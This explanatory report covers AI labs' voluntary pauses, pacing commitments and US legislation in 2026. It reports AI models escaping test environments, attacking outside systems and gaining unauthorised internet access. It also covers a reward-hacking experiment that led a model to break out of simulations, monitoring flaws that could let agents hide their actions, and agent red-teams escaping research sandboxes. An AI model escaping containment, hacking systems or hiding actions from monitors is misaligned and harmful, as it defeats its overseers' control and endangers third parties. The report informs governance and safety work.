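Karnofsky gave the most revealing reason. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause, perhaps for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. Any conditional promise has this flaw if the company that made it also judges whether the condition has been met. Anthropic could have let outsiders decide. Instead, it removed the penalty for concluding that a model had crossed a threshold, and required outside review of its new public risk reports only in limited circumstances.

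Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match the model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had strong safety measures. In April it added a reminder that it was free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

Critics mostly accepted that the old promise was unworkable, but objected that people had relied on it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected their complaints in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In one exchange he reproduces, an Anthropic researcher told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the sceptic must not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, said employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic. Karnofsky replies that the company had always reserved the right to revise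 the policy, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression it gave.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that since 2024 the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could now cross a threshold first. The narrower promise partly meets this objection, but a company in a close race will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up.

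Williams and Freund regret the loss of a signal, since a company that stopped making money to prevent a danger would be more convincing than one that published a report about it. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred that it change its policy openly rather than keep a promise it would not honor. Their view seems right about February 2026. But Karnofsky also predicted that such a policy would not lead any leading company to slow down significantly on its own, and in August OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model under the framework it had kept (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

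The conditional promises had more influence on law than the 2023 letter did. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund say these served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws required developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. According to Karnofsky, no law came close to requiring a pause.

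### A proposed ban, a restricted model and a warning

In October 2025, while Anthropic's original promise was still in force, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the 2023 letter.

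Like the 2015 summit on gene editing, the statement set conditions without naming anyone to decide when they were met. As with mirror life, the prohibition covered something that did not yet exist, so supporters did not have to stop any current work. But nobody can say in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, whereas biologists can at least describe the steps towards a mirror bacterium. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has not adopted such a ban.

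In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks. In June it released a safer version, which an Anthropic product manager described to Axios as "deliberately more conservative". The restricted release was closer to the release of GPT-2 than to a moratorium. It gave defenders time to repair their software, but Anthropic had already trained the model and could use it in its own research.

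On 4 June Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors with little human help, a process called recursive self-improvement. It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most advanced AI (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). It wrote that if an effective slowdown were possible, "we think that would likely be a good thing" (Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

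Anthropic did not ask anyone to stop immediately, though some reports suggested it had gone further. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause while preparing to sell shares to the public. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, the company thought a useful slowdown would need several leading laboratories acting together, clear rules for starting and ending the pause, and trusted oversight. This was consistent with its decision in February, since it still rejected stopping alone. No such arrangement existed, so the position did not require the company to do anything.

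On 10 June, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), suggested a step that Anthropic could take without waiting for an agreement. He said the laboratory with the best model should let everyone else use it but agree not to use it for its own frontier research. Howard did not want AI to slow down, and his point was that Anthropic was doing the opposite of what its warning implied. He claimed that his rule would stop progress, but a rival could have used the model to build a better one. At the time, Anthropic was still using its best model to develop the next.

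## AI developers pause training, July–December 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the following months OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their training, although in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to do so. Most of the halts lasted a few weeks or less, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again.

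### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) saved that day has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon passed 1,200. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

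In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. Their reasoning, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, was that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said the world might therefore need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

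The AI employees wanted the means to slow down later if necessary. Their statement did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Unlike the biologists who signed the Berg letter, they did not postpone any of their own work.

This probably made the statement easier to support. Amodei, who had not signed the 2023 letter, signed this one, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Sam Altman said the next day that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

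### OpenAI slows work on Astra

In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

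A second problem arose on 6 August, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July attack. A model has such abilities if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the first of four pauses. The last, in September, followed another incident.

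| When | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Work on Astra that did | Each activity had to meet the controls |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Some other research, under stricter controls | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
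| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | New safety and security requirements, and more evidence that the models behaved as intended |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | Work on less capable models | Proof that OpenAI had fixed the fault, and further attacks on its own defences |

Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI's August posts mention no halt to pre-training, the first and largest stage, and give no start date for the two-week pause. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, citing the Guardian, reports that the company would not say when the slowdown began or when it expected to return to its normal pace.

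OpenAI used some of the pause to extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring models adds about 20% to the computing needed to run them. This extra computing could slow the company for longer than the pause did.

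On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had critical hacking abilities but judged its safeguards good enough for release. The evidence included a test, based on the July incident, that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task. OpenAI's previous model, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This was a large improvement, though OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

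Astra was on sale by 11 September, and demand was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Outsiders cannot calculate how long the pauses delayed the model, because OpenAI had not announced a release date, but it came out within five weeks of the first announcement.

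Some people in the industry credited the statement "Pacing the Frontier" with the pauses. Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, was among them, and added that next time companies should slow down before models escape their control. The evidence that the statement led to the pauses is weak. It had not asked for a pause, and OpenAI attributed its pause to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities.

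OpenAI's promise in its Preparedness Framework to halt work on a model with critical abilities probably mattered more. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused development for safety reasons. The Astra pause is therefore the best example so far of an earlier promise leading to a pause. But OpenAI interpreted the promise narrowly and continued any Astra work that met the new controls.

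### Anthropic's summer pause

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused part of its reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer. The pause was probably under way, or had only just ended, when Anthropic made the earlier comment.

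Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company reported three incidents on 30 July, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. Anthropic stopped outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks that a model practises on. Meanwhile, it built a detector that blocks a model's attempts to escape and alerts a human. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but training in some high-risk environments was still paused pending a manual review or a better detector.

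In April, before any of these incidents, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month because staff could no longer check new ones fast enough. During the halt, they found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including tasks in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, and removed those environments until they had fixed them.

Anthropic then tested whether such flaws matter by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating and placing it in simulations of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This supports Amodei's claim that researchers can now make good use of a slowdown, at least for finding flaws in training. Anthropic does not think cheating was the only cause of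 its incidents, and some flawed environments still got through after April.

The company distinguished two kinds of pacing. Within a company, pacing means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, as Anthropic said it had done. Pacing across the industry needs rules that outsiders can verify and that governments help to arrange, and no such rules existed. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar view from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions.

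### Amodei's three steps

In early September, the leaders of both companies began arguing for slowing down together. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, reported that Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about arranging a voluntary pause with rivals.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for having changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the beginning of summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. It had hurt nobody and caused little economic damage, but he feared that equally disobedient models with greater abilities could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps, which did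 not have to happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outside assessors continuing access, close to that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
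3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Evaluators are needed to check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, though they do not slow anything down themselves. Amodei said some forms of cooperation in the second step would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

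Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm its safety. He did not want them to halt training or technical progress. He thought even one or two extra years before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support, but this did not lead to a joint pause. The heads of the leading AI companies were in a stronger position than the CRISPR pioneers who had first urged restraint on gene-edited babies eleven years earlier, because they could slow much of the work themselves.

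### OpenAI stops again

Eight days after Amodei's essay, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be working offline gained limited access to the internet. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic shut-off failed, and that staff ended the exercise manually two and a half hours after receiving an alert. The monitoring therefore detected the problem, but the response took far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had planned for in August.

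OpenAI stopped that training run and later decided to pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. This was the broadest of its pauses. Before restarting, OpenAI required staff to confirm that they had closed the gap and to search for others by attacking the company's own defences.

For the second condition, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They succeeded in some cases by using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's systems. The company fixed these and tightened its network restrictions. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it said it had found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out difficult routes or escapes that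 the monitors would detect.

Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI put the pause at 11 days, which must be counted from the incident on 20 September. It decided on the wider pause after the incident, so most of its training may have stopped for slightly less time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the company's account of the restart to 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

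### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believed developers could build it safely. But he announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest.

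No incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said the company was holding itself to a higher standard and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay applied to the main training run, and smaller-scale research continued.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, mostly from teams that train and run models, and was now moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Moving staff may slow progress on capabilities more than the delay does, because those people cannot use the delay to prepare a better training run.

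Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. But the evaluator METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks out of 26, Anthropic would advance as far in the other 20 as it would have in about 40 weeks at the previous year's speed.

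Anthropic also adopted a rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research intended to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, so those teams can use the model first. Amodei described the rule as an experiment, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, and wanted Congress to make all the leading companies wait 60 to 90 days.

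Suppose a company produces a new model every 70 days, and each one makes its research 20% faster than the last. Without a wait, the company does as much research before the next model arrives as it would have done in 84 days at the old speed (70 × 1.2). With a 14-day wait, it does 81.2 days' worth (14 + 56 × 1.2), about 3% less. With a 60-day wait, it does 72 days' worth (60 + 10 × 1.2), about 14% less. These numbers are invented, but the 14-day rule will probably slow Anthropic only slightly unless its models start to improve much more from one generation to the next. The rule may be more useful as practice for a longer wait.

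Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay the same day in which they proposed limits of their own on AI development.

### Were these moratoria?

None of these halts resulted from an agreement among developers, so they were unilateral pauses rather than moratoria. In a post quoted in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

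The AI pauses were also short. OpenAI's dated pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, whereas the recombinant DNA pause lasted seven months and the bird flu pause a year. A few weeks may matter more in AI, which changes faster than virology, but that is still too little time for a government to write rules. The companies paused to repair their own systems, not to allow time for rules, and restarted when they believed the repairs were done.

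The pauses were partial. OpenAI's August pauses left out pre-training, and Anthropic's delay left out reinforcement learning on models it had already pre-trained. Axios noted in August that both companies were slowing some work but "neither is stopping". Both also continued to sell new products. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models three weeks before his second.

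The pauses were closer to the French prion suspension of 2021, which institutions imposed on their own laboratories, than to the moratoria of 1974 and 2012. But the French laboratories needed an outside audit before restarting, while OpenAI and Anthropic judged for themselves whether they had met their own conditions.

The pauses show that a company will sometimes stop alone despite competition. Karnofsky had predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI gave up some training time during a close race, though whether this disproved the prediction depends on what counts as significant. It had a strong private reason to pause, because another breach could have harmed its customers and reputation whatever its rivals did. Companies have less reason to stop alone when the danger falls mostly on other people, or when making a model safe would take a year instead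 of two weeks.

### Companies that did not slow down

Anthropic, which paused over the summer, was only the second leading company to report a pause. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown in August with Meta, which was speeding up even though its chief scientist had signed "Pacing the Frontier".

By the beginning of September, neither Google DeepMind nor any leading Chinese developer had reported a pause, although some Google DeepMind employees had also signed the statement. A company may slow its training without announcing it, as Anthropic did before disclosing its summer pause. None of these other developers had promised to hold back training.

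### What outsiders can check

Almost everything known about these pauses comes from the companies that paused. Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, notes that people outside the company never saw the original November date for its training run and won't see the run begin. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule.

There is some independent evidence that the delay happened. In the prospectus for its public share offering, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently put off pre-training a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. False statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. The filing also shows that the company had decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei presented it as a step towards pacing.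 Critics have inferred his motives from the timing, but the delay could be real and also good publicity.

From 21 July to 11 August, the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

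The outside reviewers gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers were not free to say what it had removed. Their review examined the monitoring system and did not check whether training had stopped, so it did not verify the pause. It did find faults that OpenAI had missed, so outside access is clearly useful.

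Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei promised in September. METR used internal data and staff interviews to estimate that the company's progress had doubled in speed. Evaluators with similar access could confirm when the next pre-training run starts and whether researchers use a new model during the 14 days. They could not make Anthropic wait longer, because the company alone decides whether its safeguards are ready.

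## What governments did as AI developers slowed down

No government ordered the AI pauses of 2026 or decided when they should end. By 4 December the US government had a voluntary safety accord with six companies, and members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills, but no federal law required developers to slow down. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that day that lawmakers had not yet agreed on the main ideas for such a law.

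### President Trump and the White House Accord

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, President Trump rejected a slowdown on Truth Social. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson had said the day before that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

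Two weeks later Trump was more willing to talk about safety. On 29 September he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He had just told government agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, which quotes much of the text, lists the executives as Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. AP names Sam Altman instead of Brockman, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also lists Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

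Each company agreed to set up four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same things.
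4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and oversees the whole process.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. None of these commitments limits how fast they may develop AI. The Accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so companies have much freedom to decide what counts as an adequate check.

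On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members met the six companies on 3 December and set dates for carrying out the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee. These dates will make it easier to see which companies have kept the agreement, but the government still has no penalty for those that miss them.

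Trump's remarks remained inconsistent. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He seems to have accepted that companies should check their models more carefully, but not that the law should require it.

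### Three bills in Congress

The oldest of the three bills is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). As introduced, the bill would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan then rewrote the bill, and Obernolte has not endorsed her changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that she planned to add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement.

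Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, was still a discussion draft that week. Its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, had published an outline on 19 November.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them on 4 December:

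| Bill | What the government could stop | Who would test models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Dangerous models, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model it has not approved | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | The release of models it considers unacceptably dangerous, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits | Government evaluators working inside the companies |

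Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the speed of development. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into developing a model. CAISI could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The government would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because a developer can withhold a model from the public and still use it to build the next one. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies to release, so it might not cover this internal use.

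Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in January 2027, the limits on growth would probably not begin until July 2028. Hashim and colleagues, who give a timetable only for this bill, consider the delay the bill's biggest problem.

Some proposals are simpler. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently.

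Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. Lau and colleagues put the party's totals at a minimum of 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so even a united party would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Lawmakers also disagree about whether a federal law should override state ones. A similar disagreement over local rules contributed to the failure of the recombinant DNA bills in the 1970s.

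### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's principles

On 16 October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only when a disaster was both foreseeable and imminent. It counted as a disaster any damage above $1 billion, or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes the procedure:

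1. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer. The developer could pay them, but the payment could not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.
3. The department would ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. It could not do so itself, and no other agency could act alone.

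The draft would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

The advocates had good reason to object. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far had caused damage on the scale set out in the draft. Because the test concerns future danger, the government could act before a disaster, but only if it persuaded a judge that one was imminent. In September Amodei had warned of very costly damage within six to twelve months, and a judge might well decide that was too far off to be imminent.

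Amodei asked for more in his second essay, on 30 November. He named five principles for a federal law:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must test models and submit to audits.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law must pace the frontier, so that safety work can keep up with the most advanced models.

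He wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop more capable ones, which would be one such speed limit. Nothing like it appears in the summaries of the October draft. He also wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" for state rules, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. These positions are much closer to the SAFE AI Act than to his company's draft.

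Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but doubts that they would constrain a company that wanted to get around them. A developer could write a risk report that satisfied the law but gave outsiders little information. He adds that companies have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. A law could fix the access problem by specifying exactly what evaluators may see. Poor risk reports are harder to address, because somebody in government would have to understand the models well enough to recognise one.

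### Could a joint pause break competition law?

A company may slow down on its own, but agreeing with rivals to do so may violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, including a bare agreement to produce less. For others, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

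If a court put a joint slowdown in the first group, its safety purpose would probably not make it legal. The companies' wording could therefore matter a great deal. A promise to slow AI progress together sounds like an agreement to produce less. Companies would face less legal risk if they did safety research together and each decided its own timetable.

Lawyers disagree about which description fits. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports the view of David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, that agreements to prevent a catastrophe raise output and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have harmed their own case by talking about slowing down instead of shared safety procedures. There is also little official guidance. The federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation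 between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* that by 14 September OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether competition law would allow an industry-wide slowdown. On 15 September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the safety talks it had been holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks needed no exemption. This is consistent with OpenAI's question to Congress, because the talks seem to have concerned safety measures rather than a joint limit on development. But on 7 October Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

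Officials were hostile to the idea. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said on 15 September that he would be deeply suspicious of such requests. He thought the companies wanted barriers to keep out newcomers, according to Newspim's Korean report *오픈AI "앤스로픽·구글 딥마인드와 AI 안전 협력 중"*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the request a pretext for a cartel. In October, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable if an agreement would impose costly rules on every developer, but an agreement that slowed only the leaders would let smaller rivals catch up.

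AI developers that slow down risk being sued even if they made no agreement to do so. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September that customers had sued the four companies for allegedly coordinating a slowdown. Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ* explains that the customers date the agreement to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July and say it made their subscriptions less valuable. There is little public evidence of such an agreement. In the July statement, employees asked the government for help, and OpenAI and Anthropic later made separate decisions to pause.

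Several measures could reduce the doubt:

- **A narrow exemption.** Schiff and the Republican senator Jim Banks proposed letting companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that lawmakers had put this into the annual defence bill. It would not cover an agreement to slow down.
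- **A broader exemption.** Congress could permit specific agreements on pacing, but would have to make sure the companies did not use them to divide the market or keep out competitors.
- **New guidelines.** The agencies could say which kinds of cooperation they would not challenge. Private customers could still sue.
- **A legal limit.** If a regulator set the pace for every leading developer, as it could under the SAFE AI Act, the companies would have no need to agree among themselves.

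The last measure would also remove the fear of losing ground to a domestic rival that continued.

### China's response

*China Daily*, a state newspaper, criticised the American proposals in September. According to Finance.ua, it described the calls for restraint as a reaction to growing competition from China and pointed out that Amodei openly sought in his essay to slow Chinese progress and widen the American lead. It compared the proposed agreement to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list, and said no global safety system would be complete without China.

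This criticism is partly fair. Amodei wants an agreement with China on safety, but he also wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips. Trump presented the Accord as part of a contest with China in which "whoever wins super intelligence wins". In November, members of both parties tried to add tighter chip controls to the defence bill, partly because of a scandal over Nvidia's sales to China. Export controls may slow Chinese developers without their consent, but they make it harder to persuade China that a joint slowdown would be fair.

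The US and Chinese governments have taken one small step. During a state visit in September, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. One country could use the hotline to warn the other about a model that had escaped, but it would not limit what either country builds.

### What the pauses changed

Much of the American legislation was under way before any developer paused. The 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June already included independent safety audits and mandatory incident reports, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from earlier in the year in which 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

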